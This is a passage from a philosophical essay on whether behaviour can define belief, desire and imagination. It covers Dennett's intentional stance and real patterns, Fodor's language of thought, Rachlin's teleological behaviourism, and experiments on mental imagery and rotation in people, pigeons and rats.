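The argument shows that we can't define beliefs one at a time by what people do, but behaviour might still determine someone's beliefs and desires taken together. Over a few months, the woman who likes rain will go for more walks on wet days, turn down lifts and leave her hood down. Someone who had not noticed the weather would not do this. Rachlin, who looks for long patterns in behaviour, could give this reply.

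But a perverse interpreter can always explain what someone does by pairing a strange belief with a strange desire. Perhaps the woman hates getting wet, but believes that umbrellas attract lightning, that her neighbours drive dangerously and that hoods cause hair loss. Interpretation therefore needs some constraint that rules out such explanations.

Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role in a system, add inner states to the definition. David Lewis showed how to specify such roles without circularity. We say that there are two states, *x* and *y*, such that seeing rain tends to produce *x*, that *x* and *y* together tend to make a person take an umbrella, and so on through everything we know about belief and desire. Then *x* is the belief that it is raining and *y* is the desire to stay dry. The definition describes both roles without using the words "belief" or "desire",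 but it is true only of people who have such inner states. Dennett doesn't require these states, and chooses among interpretations by assuming that the person is rational.

### Three stances

In "Intentional Systems" (1971), and more fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as when we predict that water in a pipe will freeze. From the design stance, we ignore most of the physical details and assume that the thing will work as designed. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its setting, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. If the clock is broken, the prediction fails, and someone has to look inside.

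A chess computer is often too complicated for either method. Its programmer can seldom work out its next move by going through the program by hand, but a good player may be able to predict the move by assuming that the computer knows where the pieces are and wants to win. This is the intentional stance, and it has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
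3. Work out what it ought to want, in the same way.
4. Predict that it will do whatever would further its goals if those beliefs were true.

The woman at the window ought to believe that it is raining, because she can see it. Most people want to stay dry, so we predict that she will take an umbrella, but she doesn't. Since she is looking at the rain, it is sensible to keep the belief we attribute to her and change the desire. We can then predict that she will refuse a lift. We can reject the story about lightning and hair loss because nothing around her gives her a reason to believe it.

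The method is weak where people make mistakes, because it relies on the beliefs they ought to have. Someone who adds up a bill wrongly has a belief she ought not to have. We can't use the intentional stance to predict which wrong total she will reach, although someone who knew how she does addition might guess that she had forgotten to carry a one. Many findings in psychology concern errors like this.

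*The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* (Varella, 2018) lists Dennett's scheme alongside 12 similar ones by other writers. Several of these divide what Dennett calls the intentional stance into ascribing goals and ascribing beliefs.

### When a pattern is real

A defender of belief and desire needs a test that doesn't depend on whether people like using them, since astrologers' customers also find astrology helpful. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed such a test and illustrated it with pictures made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so each picture shows five black bars. A computer then changes some of the dots in each picture at random.

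We can always transmit such a picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits, one per dot. If only a few dots are wrong, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes far fewer bits. By a definition Dennett took from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, a series is random if it has no description shorter than the full list. If a shorter description exists, the data contain a real pattern, whether or not anyone finds it.

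We can work out roughly how much the rule saves. If a proportion *p* of the dots is wrong, the best code for the exceptions needs about

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)]

bits. With one dot in a hundred wrong, that is about 73 bits. With a quarter wrong it is about 730, and most people can still see the bars. With half wrong it is 900, so the rule saves nothing and the bars have gone. By this test, a pattern can be real even though it has many exceptions, which is just as well for anyone who predicts people.

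Different observers may also pick out different patterns in the same data. One gambler bets on the next dot by the simple rule and budgets for many losses. Another uses a complicated rule that also predicts some of the exceptions, but spends longer on each bet. If both win steadily, both patterns are real. By contrast, Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns in astrology.

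His other illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It has a grid of square cells, each on or off and each with eight neighbours. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and any other cell turns off or stays off. This rule determines everything that happens, and nothing is hidden. But some groups of cells, called gliders, keep their shape as they travel across the grid, and in principle one could build a general-purpose computer out of them and program it to play chess. By one calculation that Dennett quotes, a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across.

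Someone who applied the rule to predict what the machine does next would have to work out the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. If they guessed that it was playing chess, they could just think about White's best move, though they would sometimes be wrong because the program might play badly or a stray glider might damage the machine. We save similar effort when we predict that a man will duck if we throw a brick at him, without considering the light reaching his eyes or the chemistry of his nerves.

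This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a complete physical account would leave no patterns for mental terms to describe. But tides and wallpaper also pass this test, so we need some other reason to call a particular pattern a belief. In *Really Real Patterns* (2022), Tyler Millhouse finds it unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to realism. Millhouse proposes a stricter test, under which a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can translate the system's physical states into that pattern. An interpretation that needed a separate exception for every act would require a long program, and so would fail.

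### Counting the links

Neal Miller's argument about thirst is another defence of mental terms on grounds of economy. In his example, six links through one state replace nine direct links between causes and effects. In general, *m* causes and *n* effects require *m* × *n* direct links, or *m* + *n* links through the state. With two causes and two effects, both totals are four, so the state saves nothing. With ten of each, it reduces the number of links from 100 to 20.

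The saving matters only if a single state predicts the results correctly. Suppose that a day without water makes a rat drink 20 millilitres and press a lever 60 times for a sip, and that salty food makes it drink 10 millilitres. If both treatments work through one state, and both measures rise in proportion to it, the rat that ate the salty food should press 30 times. If it presses 60 times, the diagram with six links, which assumes a single state, is wrong.

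Miller had already seen this with hunger. In 1950 he, Clark Bailey and James Stevenson reported on rats with damage to the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. These rats ate far more than normal ones when food was freely available, but they worked less hard for it and were more easily put off by a bitter taste. A single quantity called hunger could not explain these results, since it would have had to rise and fall at the same time.

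In 1996 the psychologist Andrew Whiten applied the argument to animals that watch one another. A chimpanzee might learn separately that a rival who saw the food being hidden will go straight to it, that a rival who looked into the box will go straight to it, and so on for each combination of sign and action. Or it might need fewer links if it classed the rival as one that knows where the food is, and linked each sign to that class and the class to each action. Whiten suggested that an animal that does this has begun to read minds. But the state that reduces the number of links is in the chimpanzee doing the watching, and would reduce it even if nothing in the rival corresponded to that state.

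The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in "Black Box Inference" (1998) that we should decide by experiment whether to introduce a state between causes and effects, and proposed a way to do so. One relevant comparison is between rats given the same treatment. If a state of thirst causes both drinking and lever-pressing, and is stronger in some rats than in others for unknown reasons, the rats that drink more should also press more. If each treatment acts on each behaviour separately, there is no reason to expect this. Such a correlation supports a common cause, though that cause could be something as ordinary as the rat's size.

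A short description can succeed without naming an inner cause. Moving crates onto a lorry's roof, draining a low-mounted fuel tank or raising the trailer bed changes how steep a slope the lorry can stand on, how fast it can take a corner and how far it tips forward when it brakes. An engineer can calculate all three effects from the height of the centre of gravity. But the centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a part of the lorry, and it may lie in empty air.

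Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity for this reason. He also defines his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that fits around all the socks he has ever lost. This point is as precisely defined as a centre of gravity, but it has no use. Beliefs resemble centres of gravity because they help us to describe real forces and regularities.

### Interpreting what history cannot explain

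Gordon Foxall took much of his method from Dennett, but he uses it only after a behavioural explanation has failed. In his chapter of the volume by Zilio and Carrara, he divides intentional behaviourism into three stages. In the first, a researcher explains what consumers do wholly by their situation and the consequences of buying, and tests this model until it fails, which happens when the researcher can't find the stimuli needed to explain a purchase. In the second, the researcher treats the consumer as an idealised system that gets the most benefit it can, and ascribes to it the desires, beliefs, emotions and perceptions that would make the purchase intelligible. In the third, the researcher checks whether theories and research about cognition support this interpretation.

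Suppose a woman has for years bought one of three brands of coffee, usually the cheapest. Her history and the prices predict most of her purchases. One week she buys a more expensive fourth brand that she has never tried, although the shop has not advertised it or moved it to another shelf. Foxall could say that she believes this company treats its growers better and wants them to have a decent living. At the third stage, he might look at research on how people weigh such considerations against price, or on how social groups reward their members for buying the right things. He also draws on Ainslie's idea that short-range and long-range interests compete within one person.

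Foxall (2007), in *Rachlin*, argues that the first stage should not go on for ever, because a behaviourist should be able to limit the range of consequences that could realistically have caused the behaviour. Without a limit, one can always suggest that the expensive coffee won a neighbour's approval, or that buying something new was once rewarded in a different shop. Dennett raised the same difficulty about the man who hands over his wallet.

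Foxall calls what the woman does "behaviour" if he can trace it to such stimuli and "action" if he can't, though the two may look exactly alike. In his view, these terms belong to two languages for a single subject matter rather than naming two kinds of thing, and we turn to the language of action because the language of behaviour has failed.

In the same volume, Foxall and the behaviour analyst Jorge Oliveira-Castro debate the place of psychological concepts in behaviour analysis. A behaviour analyst could object that failing to find the stimuli may show only that the records are poor. If the woman's phone turned out to contain a message from her sister recommending the coffee, her purchase would be reclassified from action to behaviour, although nothing about her had changed. Foxall's view of the two languages partly answers this objection, since he never said that the difference was in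 her. But he also says that intentional language is the only recourse when the stimuli cannot be found, which is too strong, because a researcher could keep looking or admit that nobody knows why she bought the coffee.

A more serious problem is that the second stage comes in when evidence is scarcest. If a single odd purchase is our only evidence, we can find a belief and a desire to fit it as easily as Skinner's critics could find a stimulus. Foxall's first test of an interpretation is that it should make the behaviour more intelligible and perhaps more predictable. I would require both. If the woman is concerned about growers, we would expect her to change her brand of chocolate too, and to go back to the old coffee if a newspaper reports that the new company cheats its suppliers. We would expect neither if she merely wanted a change.

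### Thermostats and sliding stones

If everything we can usefully treat as rational has beliefs, a thermostat may have some. We can say that it "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees, "believes" the room is at 18 and so turns on the boiler. Dennett accepts that belief, in a very minimal form, may begin with systems about this simple. In *The Intentional Stance* he imagines gradually giving a thermostat more ways to detect and affect the state of the house, and he finds no point at which real belief suddenly begins.

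He sees less reason to ascribe beliefs and desires to the lectern in a lecture hall. If we say that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we can predict that it will not move, but we already knew that. The case for describing the thermostat this way is only slightly stronger, because anyone who knows that a switch closes below 20 degrees can predict what it will do without mentioning beliefs.

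Chisholm applied a similar test to a cash register that "knows that 7 and 5 are 12". We can replace that description with the statement that pressing the keys marked 7 and 5 produces a slip marked 12, and lose nothing. We can't replace the description of the woman who likes rain in this way, because she can respond to the weather in endlessly many ways. Chisholm asked whether we can do without mental words, and Dennett asks what we save by using them, but both tests separate these cases in the same way.

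Some things only look purposeful. In Death Valley, heavy stones leave long, almost straight, parallel tracks across the ground, as if they were heading somewhere. Varella reports that light winds move them along with thin sheets of melting ice. Crediting the stones with a destination would not help anyone predict when they will move next, but a weather forecast might. By the standard of the intentional stance, therefore, not everything that reminds us of a person is a believer. The standard may still be too loose, because Ned Block's imagined machine, which looks up all its replies in a vast table, would pass any test of prediction, and many philosophers deny that it would believe anything.

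Dennett argues in *The Intentional Stance* that a being able to calculate the motion of every particle could predict what people do without the intentional stance, but would still miss something. It could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he telephones an order for shares. But he could have placed the same order by letter, or in different words, with the same effect on the market. Unless the being saw what these sequences had in common, it would not know why the differences between them didn't matter. The pattern they share is therefore more than a convenience for people who can't do the calculations.

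### Two accounts of Ella

Critics have asked whether this makes beliefs real or only convenient. The hardest case Dennett considers is a woman called Ella, whom two acquaintances, Brown and Jones, have interpreted for years. They agree about most of what she thinks, and each predicts her well, but their predictions sometimes differ. Each is sometimes wrong, as Brown is about whether she will order steak or lobster, and each treats his own failures as noise. Dennett holds that there may be no pattern in these failures that would let either of them improve, and no deeper fact about which of them has described what Ella really believes. He thinks this could be true even if they disagreed about whether she would take her own life.

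The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett makes a more radical claim, because his rival interpretations can lead to different predictions, while changing temperature scales cannot. He grants that in the last moments before Ella acted, the evidence would favour whoever was right. But he thinks one could tell who was right earlier only by leaving the intentional stance and examining her in physical detail.

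That may be so for a sudden impulse. But most serious decisions show in what people do beforehand, such as settling their affairs or saying goodbye, and an interpreter who dismisses these acts as noise is interpreting badly. Dennett has shown that two equally good accounts of a person could disagree about something important, though he has not given an example of a real person for whom they do. Much about Ella also does not depend on the interpreter's choice, since Dennett accepts that an account can be plainly wrong when its defenders need ever more far-fetched excuses.

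Dennett also insists that beliefs have effects. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people can read it, and its meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or lettering does. For Dennett, finding a difference that one can manipulate and test in this way just is finding a cause. A behaviourist can answer that the experimenter changed the sign, not a belief, and that the sign's effect depends on who has learned English. But we would also expect "Lunch on the house" to draw a crowd in New York, though it shares only one word with the first sign. The easiest way to explain what the signs have in common is to say what people believe after reading them.

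Dennett declines to call his view either realism or instrumentalism (the view that beliefs are just tools for prediction), because he thinks it is clearer than either label. It seems clear enough to me without one. The patterns exist whatever anyone thinks, and there may be some choice about how to divide them into beliefs.

### Sentences in the head

Jerry Fodor went further in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987), arguing that to believe something is to have a sentence in one's brain, written in an inner code, which plays a particular part in causing what one does. If he is right, everyday talk of beliefs works because it describes those causes, and it fails when something interferes with them. Dennett calls this "industrial-strength Realism" and compares it to how he made his pictures, using a program that drew perfect bars and then added noise.

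Dennett describes another way to get nearly the same picture. He starts with dots that are most crowded around five places in each row and thin out gradually between them, so there are no edges. He then picks three dots at random, one above another, makes them all the colour of the majority, and repeats this many times. Fairly sharp bars appear, though no step involves drawing a bar. Similarly, he suggests, beliefs may seem more definite than anything in the brain because we state them in separate words.

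In an older dispute about dispositions, Geach objected that no physicist would be content to hear that magnetised iron is simply iron of which certain "if … then" statements are true. The physicist would look for an actual difference between it and unmagnetised iron. Ullin Place, a philosopher and psychologist, replied that Ryle was explaining what such statements mean and had left it to scientists to find out why they are true. But Place conceded that Ryle reportedly thought some mental dispositions might have no underlying basis at all, and that Geach's answer to that was "devastating".

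Geach is surely right that two people who would behave differently in the same circumstances must differ internally. But Fodor also needs that internal difference to involve something like a sentence. Physicists found that many tiny regions in a magnet point the same way. They found nothing that resembled the statement "this attracts nails", and the inner basis of a belief could be equally unlike a sentence.

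Dennett took an example of this from a conversation about chess programs, in which a designer complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful to anyone playing against the program, although no line of its code gave that instruction. The habit resulted from many other features working together. Fodor replied that he was talking about different cases, in which a particular thought occurs to someone and leads to another thought or to an act. A program can have a general tendency that isn't written in its code, but it has to represent the position on the board to choose a move. This is a good reply, and it applies to Dennett's own machine in the Game of Life, which could not play chess unless some of its gliders stood for pieces and squares.

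Fodor's theory would also explain something that the intentional stance takes for granted. Anyone who can think that the dog bit the postman can also think that the postman bit the dog. We would expect this if thoughts, like sentences, were made of parts that recombine. Dennett can predict from the stance that a rational creature will have both abilities, but this doesn't explain how it comes to have them. He could reply that some other kind of mechanism may produce them, and in 1991 he thought that Fodor's theory went well beyond the evidence.

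The best everyday evidence for separate inner beliefs is that one piece of news can change many actions at once. When a driver hears that the bridge is closed, she heads for the tunnel, rings the office to say she will be late and warns her husband not to come the same way. If she then learns that the news was false, she reverses all three. Her behaviour fits two explanations and does not show which is right. The more natural one is that a single thing in her changed and then changed back, as in Miller's diagram of a state with many effects. The other is that her brain stored the news as small adjustments to millions of connections, with no part that could be singled out as the belief.

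## Imagination and its part in perception

Many people are sure that they see a picture when they imagine a bridge, but hardly anyone claims to notice a sentence in their brain when they come to believe that the bridge is closed. Imagining is therefore harder than believing to account for if mental words are treated as descriptions of behaviour. The problem also troubled John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism. *Experience and Theory as Determinants of Attitudes toward Mental Representation* recounts that he at first claimed to have vivid mental images, but by 1913 was denying that images existed.

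The word "imagination" has many uses, which the philosopher P. F. Strawson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on imagination, called "a very diverse and scattered family". We can imagine a smell, imagine that the trains are on strike, or wrongly imagine that a colleague dislikes us. Psychologists mostly study mental imagery, which is narrower. *Are Theories of Imagery Theories of Imagination?* defines it as experience that resembles perceiving but occurs without the external stimulus that perceiving would need. A good theory of imagery might therefore explain little about why we wrongly imagine that a colleague dislikes us.

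### Two people and a lion

In *Teleological behaviourism or what it means to imagine a lion*, Rachlin supposes that someone asks two people in a room to imagine a lion. One closes her eyes and says she can see it walking about, with its mane and tail. The other runs screaming from the room. Most people would say that the woman with her eyes closed is imagining a lion, and would worry about the other person. Rachlin thinks that the person who runs is clearly imagining a lion, and that the woman with her eyes closed is imagining a film of a lion.

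On the most familiar account, imagining a lion means having an inner picture of one. On this view, the woman in the chair is describing such a picture, and she would be imagining just as much if she kept quiet. The runner may have one too, but her running doesn't show that she does. Rachlin objects that the brain has no sense organs to look at a picture with, and that if it did, they would show us nerves, not lions. Skinner made much the same objection when he imagined developing a photograph on the back of the brain.

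Skinner accepted that people have the experience of imagining but denied that it involves an inner picture. He described it as "seeing in the absence of the thing seen". He held that seeing is something a person does, so circumstances other than an object in front of them can bring it about. Through conditioning, a dinner bell that has regularly come before food may make someone see food as well as salivate. People may also see absent things because doing so is useful. In *Science and Human Behavior*, Skinner asks the reader to think of a cube with all its faces painted red, cut into 27 equal smaller cubes, and to count how many of these have three red faces, two, one or none. The answers are 8, 12, 6 and 1. Someone could work them out in words, but Skinner thought the problem was easier for a person who could see the cubes, either on paper or privately.

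A post on the blog of the Association for Behavior Analysis International (ABAI, 2025) explains another of his examples, in which a man briefly "sees" his absent lover in a crowd. Because he badly wants to see her, women who merely resemble her can cause him to "see" her. His history with her has also made the sight of her rewarding in itself.

*Mental imagery in animals* (Blaisdell, 2019) describes a classroom exercise by Leuba in 1940 that looks like conditioned sensation of this kind. Leuba hypnotised a student and pricked his hand about eight times while tapping a small can with a pencil. After the student woke, Leuba made various noises. When he tapped the can, the student scratched his hand and reported that it smarted and itched, and he stopped scratching when the tapping stopped. This is poor evidence, since a student hypnotised in front of his class has good reason to oblige his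 teacher.

On Skinner's account, the woman in the chair is imagining because she sees a lion that isn't there, and the runner is imagining only if she sees one too. This account doesn't need an inner picture, but it relies heavily on the word "see". Skinner doesn't independently describe what seeing is when there is nothing to look at and the person doesn't move.

Rachlin's definition doesn't have that difficulty, because it mentions only overt behaviour. For him, to imagine something is to behave in its absence as one normally would in its presence. Gilbert Ryle anticipated this view in *The Concept of Mind*, where he compared imagining to pretending. A child pretending to be a bear growls and crawls into a "cave" under the table, and nobody supposes that the real pretending is a hidden process separate from this behaviour.

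The runner fits Rachlin's definition less well than he suggests. If she believes there is a lion in the room, she is deluded, and is "imagining" it only in the sense that people imagine a colleague dislikes them. If she is playing along with the request, she will probably stop in the corridor and laugh. Rachlin can use this difference, since he recommends looking at longer stretches of behaviour. But over a longer stretch, a woman who is playing along doesn't behave as she would if a lion were there, because she doesn't lock the door behind her or ring the police. "As one would in its presence" therefore has to mean "in some of the ways one would", and Rachlin doesn't specify which.

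The woman in the chair, however, fits Rachlin's definition better than he allows. People at a zoo do not run from the lion. They stand still and remark on its mane, which is more or less what she is doing. By his own test, she could be imagining a lion behind a fence rather than a film of one.

By Rachlin's definition, a person who sits silently picturing something is doing almost nothing that counts as imagining. In his 2012 reply to critics, he treated silent picturing, like silent speech, as part of the mechanism behind overt behaviour and not as imagining. Ryle considered the silent case more carefully. He argued that a man who pictures his old nursery is not looking at a likeness of it, but is himself somewhat like a man looking at the nursery. Ryle's description is better than Rachlin's, although it leaves open how the two men are alike.

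### The actor who feels nothing

Suppose an actor runs from an invisible lion every night and terrifies the audience while thinking about supper. He is not afraid and pictures nothing. If imagining requires an inner picture, he isn't imagining a lion, though he may have done so in rehearsal. He isn't imagining one on Skinner's account either, because he sees no lion and his running depends on his cue and the applause. Rachlin holds instead that good acting is itself good imagination, not the result of it, so this actor is imagining very well, whatever he is thinking about.

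Rachlin is right that we can call a performance imaginative without asking what went through the performer's head. But suppose a second performer learned exactly the same steps from a director who told him that he was escaping from a fire. If movements alone determined what a performer was imagining, this man would be imagining a lion without knowing that a lion was involved. Ryle's comparison with pretending accounts for this case better, because someone who pretends adapts what he does to how the real thing would go. If a ladder stood across the exit, an actor playing a man chased by a lion might pull it down after him to block the lion, which an actor playing a man escaping from a fire would have no reason to do.

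The ladder gives us an observable test that requires neither a picture nor a feeling. The actor passes the test and the silent woman in the chair never takes it, which suggests that "imagine" refers to a skill in his case and a kind of experience in hers. Rachlin's definition fits the skill, but applying it to what the woman is doing amounts to proposing that scientists use the word differently.

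### What an inner picture would have to be

Philosophers who believe in mental images need not believe that anyone looks at them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* distinguishes pictorialists, who think the representations behind our imagery work roughly like pictures, from descriptionalists, who think they work more like language or computer code. Both accept that people experience mental imagery. The article compares the question to asking how a box produces a crude image of a rabbit on its surface. A slide projector inside might produce it, or a computer might switch dots on and off according to a string of ones and zeros. Nobody could tell which by studying the rabbit, and for the same reason a woman's report that she sees a lion does not settle how her brain represents it.

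Dennett argued in 1969 that imagining is more like describing than picturing. If you imagine a tiger, you probably cannot say how many stripes it has, whereas a picture of a tiger has a definite number. If you imagine a tall woman in a hat, you may be unable to say whether she was wearing a watch, although a photograph that showed her wrists would settle it. Ned Block, Jerry Fodor and others replied that photographs are only one kind of picture. A child's stick figure, for example, can leave open whether the person is wearing a watch. The reply works less well for the stripes, since even a stick-figure tiger has a definite number of them, but Fodor suggested that a blurred photograph might not.

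Brain damage provides another kind of evidence. In 1978 Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti asked two patients in Milan, who ignored things on their left after a stroke or similar injury, to describe the cathedral square from memory. When the patients imagined facing the cathedral, they mostly named buildings that would have been on their right. When they imagined standing on the cathedral steps with their backs to the cathedral, they named the buildings they had left out. They evidently remembered both sides of the square. A list of facts about the square gives no obvious reason for the omissions to change sides, so something in these patients seems to have represented the square from a point of view, as a picture does. But a description that listed the buildings in order from left to right would also represent the square from a point of view.

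### Seeing what is out of sight

Imagination seems to matter in ordinary perception too, because we rarely sense all of what we perceive. Rachlin (2012) discusses this in *Making IBM's Computer, Watson, Human*, where he asks what a quiz-playing computer would need to be human. He separates sensation from perception by what a person's behaviour distinguishes. Sensing is telling apart simple things that are present now, such as red and green lights, while perceiving is telling apart complex situations that take time, such as a ball game and an opera.

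Only a small part of a game is present at any moment. Somebody who walks onto a tennis court carrying a racket is already behaving as the whole game requires, although nobody has hit a ball. By Rachlin's definition this person is partly imagining the game, since most of it is absent. For Rachlin, the function of imagination in perception is therefore to extend behaviour backwards and forwards from the present fragment to the whole situation. In his reply to critics, he describes someone listening quietly to a Mozart quartet. We could relate the listener's behaviour to single notes, to melodies, to the movement or to Mozart's works in general, and Rachlin thinks the broader descriptions come closer to the person's consciousness.

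This account explains why a tennis player can be wrong-footed, which would be impossible if she responded only to where the ball is now. But a great deal of behaviour also counts as imagining on this account. Pavlov's dog salivates at the bell as it would at food, so it must be imagining food. Rachlin might accept that, but most of us would prefer to say that the dog anticipates food, and to leave open whether it imagines any.

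In "Imagination and Perception" (1970), Strawson reached a similar view of perception from a very different starting point, the ideas of Hume and Kant. To see something as a dog, even when it is lying silent, is to see it as a thing that could get up and bark. To recognise it as your neighbour's dog is to connect it with the animal you saw last week. Strawson thought other perceptions of the dog, past and merely possible, are in some way alive in the present one, but he did not think you need to form images of the dog moving or barking.

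Much of this shows in behaviour. You are not astonished when the dog barks, but you would be if a china dog did. A behaviourist could treat seeing something as a dog as being ready to react in such ways. Strawson went further, holding that the thought of a dog is part of how the thing looks and does not just accompany the look. It is hard to find any behaviour that would distinguish these two possibilities.

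Wilfrid Sellars, another philosopher working from Kant, made a stronger claim in "The Role of Imagination in Kant's Theory of Experience" (1978). When we see an apple, he argued, we see it as having a red far side and cool white flesh. We imagine the far side and the flesh rather than see them, and this makes them part of the experience, not merely things we believe in. On his account, perceiving an object involves building a model of it out of what we sense and what we imagine, and the model always presents the object from where we are standing.

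A wax apple may still look juicy to someone who knows it is wax, which helps to show why Sellars thought belief was not enough. The example suggests that the apparent juiciness comes from a process that knowledge doesn't fully control, but it doesn't show that this process makes an image of juice.

Bence Nanay, in a 2010 paper and his later book *Mental Imagery*, defines imagery as perceptual processing that sensory input does not directly trigger. Neuroscientists can test for such processing, and people may be unaware of it. When a cat sits behind a picket fence, light from the hidden strips of cat never reaches the eye, yet we see one cat rather than a row of slices. Psychologists call this amodal completion, and Nanay considers it a case of imagery. In a 2010 experiment, Fraser Smith and Lars Muckli showed volunteers photographs of scenes with one quarter covered. They recorded activity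 in the part of the visual cortex that corresponds to the covered quarter, and from this activity alone they could tell better than chance which scene a person was looking at.

That is good evidence of an inner process, because the covered quarter was the same blank patch in every scene. It's weaker evidence of an image, since the activity may carry information about the rest of the scene without depicting what lies behind the patch. Completion also differs from deliberate imagining. If you hold a pencil so that your hand covers the middle, you can picture the hidden part as snapped in two, but the pencil will still look whole. Similarly, Blaisdell leaves amodal completion out of his review of animal imagery because other processes readily explain it. Nanay can answer that imagery need not be voluntary, but "imagery" then covers something that most people have never noticed and cannot alter,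 which is very different from the example of the woman with her lion.

Skinner explained completion by a person's history. People who glimpse a ring with a small gap often see a complete ring, and he thought this was because they had encountered so many complete ones. He suggested that it might not happen to someone who had spent his working life handling piston rings that have a gap. This prediction is testable, and a functional description is enough to state it. But that description leaves out how the history changes what happens in the half second after the glimpse, which is what interests Nanay.

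### Mistaking seeing for imagining

Cheves Perky (1910) asked people to look at a spot on a screen and imagine an object there, such as a tomato, a book, a leaf or a banana. Behind the screen, an assistant projected a faint coloured shape of that object and slowly strengthened it until anyone coming into the room could see it. The participants went on believing that they were imagining it. Some noticed something odd. One, for example, had been trying to imagine a banana lying flat and was surprised to find it upright, like the projected one. Others added details that were not in the projection, such as a readable title on the book.

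Perky's result shows that people can fail to tell seeing something faint from imagining it. Rachlin could describe this functionally as a failure to discriminate, like failing to tell apart two similar shades of green. Perky's participants also had no reason to suspect a trick. Later work by Sydney Segal is harder to explain this way. In 1970 she and Vincent Fusella found that people who were picturing something became worse at detecting a faint light, while people who were imagining a sound became worse at detecting a faint tone. General distraction would not produce that pattern. Imagining seems to use some of the same processes as perceiving in the corresponding sense.

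MacKisack, Aldworth and colleagues (2016), in *On Picturing a Candle*, piece together what happens in the brain when a volunteer in a scanner hears the word "candle" and pictures one. Activity in the temporal lobes, which store information about how things look, sets off activity in the visual areas at the back of the brain. This is roughly the reverse of what happens when the volunteer sees a candle. Regions in the frontal and parietal lobes help form and hold the image. Seeing a real candle produces stronger activity than imagining one.

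In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023), Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming tested whether people use that difference in strength to tell what is real. More than 600 online participants imagined a pattern of slanted lines while watching flickering noise, like the static on an old television. On the final trial, a real pattern slowly appeared in the noise for some of them, and the researchers then asked for the first time whether anything had been there. They could ask each participant only once, because people who have been asked know that real patterns may appear. Imagining the same pattern as the one on the screen made people more likely to report it, whereas it should have made them less likely to do so if they simply discounted whatever they were deliberately imagining. Participants whose experience was more vivid were also more likely to call it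 real.

Dijkstra and Fleming concluded that the brain adds imagined and perceived signals together, and that people judge something to be real when the total passes a threshold. Perky's projections presumably stayed below it. In a 2025 follow-up by Dijkstra and other colleagues, 26 people did a similar task in a scanner, with a real pattern on half of the trials. The strength of activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, predicted whether a person judged the pattern real, even on trials when the screen showed only noise.

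Explaining these results requires an inner process that shares something measurable with seeing. The results do not favour pictorialists over descriptionalists, because two signals could add up in this way whether the brain encodes the lines as a picture or as a list of angles. They do count against Rachlin's separation of imagining from the covert picturing that he assigned to mechanism, because what participants said about the world depended on what they were picturing and how strongly.

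### Turning shapes in the head

Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings of objects made from ten cubes. In half the pairs the two drawings showed the same object from different angles, and in the other half they showed an object and its mirror image. The participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different". When the objects were the same, the time they took rose in a straight line with the angle between the drawings. For an angle of θ degrees it was roughly

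*t* = 1 + θ/60

seconds, so a pair that differed by 60 degrees took about two seconds and an upside-down pair about four. People seemed to be turning one object in their heads at 60 degrees a second until it matched the other. It took them no longer to allow for a turn in depth than for a turn in the plane of the page, although a turn in depth changes the drawing far more. They must therefore have been comparing solid objects and not flat outlines.

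The straight line is hard to explain without an inner process that takes longer for larger angles. The process need not involve a picture, because a computer that updated a list of coordinates a few degrees at a time would produce the same line. Zenon Pylyshyn, the best-known critic of mental pictures, argued that people in many imagery experiments simply act out what they know about real movement. If an experimenter asks you to imagine a speck travelling across a map, you will take longer over a longer journey because you know that longer journeys take more time. This objection is weaker against Shepard and Metzler's experiment, because they asked people only whether the objects were the same.

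When the behaviourist J. J. McDowell suggested mental rotation as a test for a humanlike machine, Rachlin answered that it would be extremely easy to build a machine that passed, but that nobody would think it human if it failed at love, fear and the rest. This is a fair reply about what makes something human, but it doesn't explain what the eight participants were doing during those four seconds.

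Pigeons are useful here because they cannot act out an experimenter's instructions. Blaisdell describes how Valerie Hollard and Juan Delius (1982) trained pigeons to peck a shape 15 times and then choose between an identical shape and its mirror image. When the experimenters rotated the two choices, people took longer at larger angles, as before, but the pigeons did not, although they made more errors at the largest rotations. Hollard and Delius thought the birds processed the shapes more efficiently than people do. In 1997, however, a group using a different procedure found that pigeons did take longer at larger angles, so the contrast between the species is doubtful.

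Julie Neiworth and Mark Rilling (1987) showed pigeons a clock hand that started at 12 and moved round at a constant speed. On some trials it vanished at 3 o'clock and reappeared later, either where it would have been if it had kept moving or somewhere it could not have reached in the time. The birds learned to peck one key for possible reappearances and another for impossible ones. They then did well with two new positions, 158 degrees, which is between the trained positions of 135 and 180 degrees, and 202 degrees, which is beyond both. Remembering particular displays would not be enough for this. But as Blaisdell points out, a pigeon could succeed by working out where the hand should be from the time that had passed, without anything like an image of it.

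### Rats and a hidden light

Blaisdell's own experiments test whether an animal acts on something it cannot currently see. In one, which Cynthia Fast and Blaisdell published in 2011, rats could earn food by pressing a lever when either of two lights was on by itself, but not when both were on. The experimenters then turned on one light and either left the second in view, unlit, or covered it. The rats pressed less when the second light was covered.

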